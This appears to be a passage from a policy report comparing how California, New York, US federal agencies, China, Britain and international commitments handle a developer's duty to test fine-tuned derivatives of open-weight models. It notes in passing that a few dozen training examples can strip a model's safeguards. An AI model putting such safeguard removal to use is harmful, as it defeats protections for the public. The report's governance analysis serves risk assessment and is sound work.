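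| Law | The original developer's duty on derivatives | When a modifier becomes responsible | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm from the model and its derivatives | After fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | No express duty to test them; large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | After using more than 10²⁶ operations of its own to train a frontier model | Took effect in January 2026 |
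| RAISE Act, New York | Close to SB 53 after amendments | Close to SB 53 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which was 30% of the smallest training run it covered and close to the EU's one third. This threshold was fixed, so it didn't rise with the size of the original model. At current H100 prices, that much compute would cost about $60 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute requirement would also meet the $10 million one. The original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care when fine-tuning fell below the threshold. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled.

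Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so. Any compute threshold has this weakness, including the EU's. It is a reason to select models by capability as well as size, whether the developer has to test the checkpoint or its derivatives.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, relies on disclosure. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of one, before releasing it. The law doesn't require them to test the model by fine-tuning it for harmful tasks.

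SB 53 can make a company's promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Meta's framework commits the company to testing a model by training it on dangerous subjects before publishing the weights. If SB 53 covers the model, skipping that test could break the law. A developer whose framework does not mention modified versions takes on no such duty, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

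SB 53 also sets an unusual baseline for catastrophic risk. Its definition excludes information that people can already get from public sources other than foundation models, the law's term for broadly trained general-purpose models. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's open model gives the same answers. This is close to the fixed baseline without modern AI that some researchers recommend for marginal claims.

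In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. That version would have required large developers to describe how they test whether someone could modify a model in a way that makes critical harm more likely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

### Federal reports and guidance

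President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained an early form of worst-case reasoning. It defined powerful "dual-use" models by their dangerous capabilities, even if the developer had added safeguards to stop people from using those capabilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order also led to a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. In July 2024 the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence on marginal risk, watch for warning signs and be ready to act. The NTIA assessed the models of 2024, which were far less capable than today's, so its conclusion is weak evidence about a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its advice to keep checking is more relevant today.

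NIST's guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is voluntary. Drafts from July 2024 and January 2025 advise developers to estimate the risk of misuse before release and to consider how access to the weights would help people get around safeguards. This advice supports testing modified versions of a model, but it lets developers decide what kind of attacker to assume.

### China, Britain and international commitments

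China's main rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in China. A company that fine-tunes an open model and offers it as a chatbot is responsible for that service, no matter how little training it did. The rules apply less clearly to a developer that only publishes weights.

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidance on security requirements in 2024 that told service providers building on another company's foundation model to use one registered with the authorities. Its later guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* from September 2025, warns that flaws in open foundation models can spread to models built on them. Registration gives the authorities some control over which models Chinese companies build on, but none over people who download the weights in other countries.

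Export controls could apply to publishing model weights. In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate or mutate malware, and restricting AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reported. The draft was open for comment later that month. Its effect on open-weight models depends on whether posting weights on a public website counts as an export, and whether a general model that is good at hacking counts as a technology or tool covered by the draft. If both do, regulators will also have to decide whether to judge the model as published or after fine-tuning. Filtering would not necessarily exempt a model, since Moonshot's filtered model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's in-house exploit test.

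In Britain, the AI Security Institute has produced the official work that deals most directly with fine-tuning. Gomes cites its finding that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. The institute publishes research and advice but has no power to stop a release.

At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised governments that their risk assessments would consider whether safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". It is plainly foreseeable that people will fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, so a developer that tests only the model as released arguably breaks the promise. But the commitments don't mention fine-tuning, and nobody can enforce this reading because they are voluntary.

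### Arguments over a duty to assess derivatives

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that it was unfair to hold developers responsible for what others do with their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would make both the person who misused a model and its original developer liable. She expected developers to release less in response, which would hurt universities and small companies that depend on open models.

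The objection is strongest against strict liability, which makes a developer pay for any harm, however careful the developer was. SB 1047 required reasonable care, and the EU's rules require providers to assess foreseeable risks. Both concern what a developer does before release, which it fully controls. Both also shift responsibility to modifiers who do a lot of their own training.

Cost is a more practical objection, since few start-ups could afford a study like OpenAI's. However, most start-ups fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Code of Practice lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. At current rental prices, 10²⁵ operations cost about $20 million, so spending another $1 million on computing for a red team would add about 5%. Data and expert staff would add to the cost, which a wealthy company can absorb more easily than a new one.

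Nvidia, Meta and the other companies behind the July 2026 letter urged the US government not to restrict open weights. A duty to assess derivatives is much narrower than a ban, because it prevents a release only when the results are bad. But the companies have reason to worry about how regulators would write it, since a law that demanded proof of safety without stating an attack budget could block every capable open model. Stating a budget would address much of this concern and stop developers from assuming a conveniently weak attacker. Neither the EU nor California specifies an attack budget for misuse in its rules.

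Supporters of a legal duty point out that voluntary assessments leave release decisions to the least cautious developer. *Beyond the Binary* gives a 2025 example in which Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, and an open model can't keep some of the safeguards Anthropic used. The paper also warns against regulators examining closed models closely while giving equally capable open ones little oversight.

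A duty in one region may do little if developers elsewhere ignore it. The EU's guidelines let a developer explicitly exclude the European market, after which a company that builds the model into a product for Europe becomes the model's provider. That company is then responsible for the product, but anyone in Europe can still download the weights. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so whether anyone has to test derivatives before the most capable weights go online depends heavily on what the Chinese government requires.
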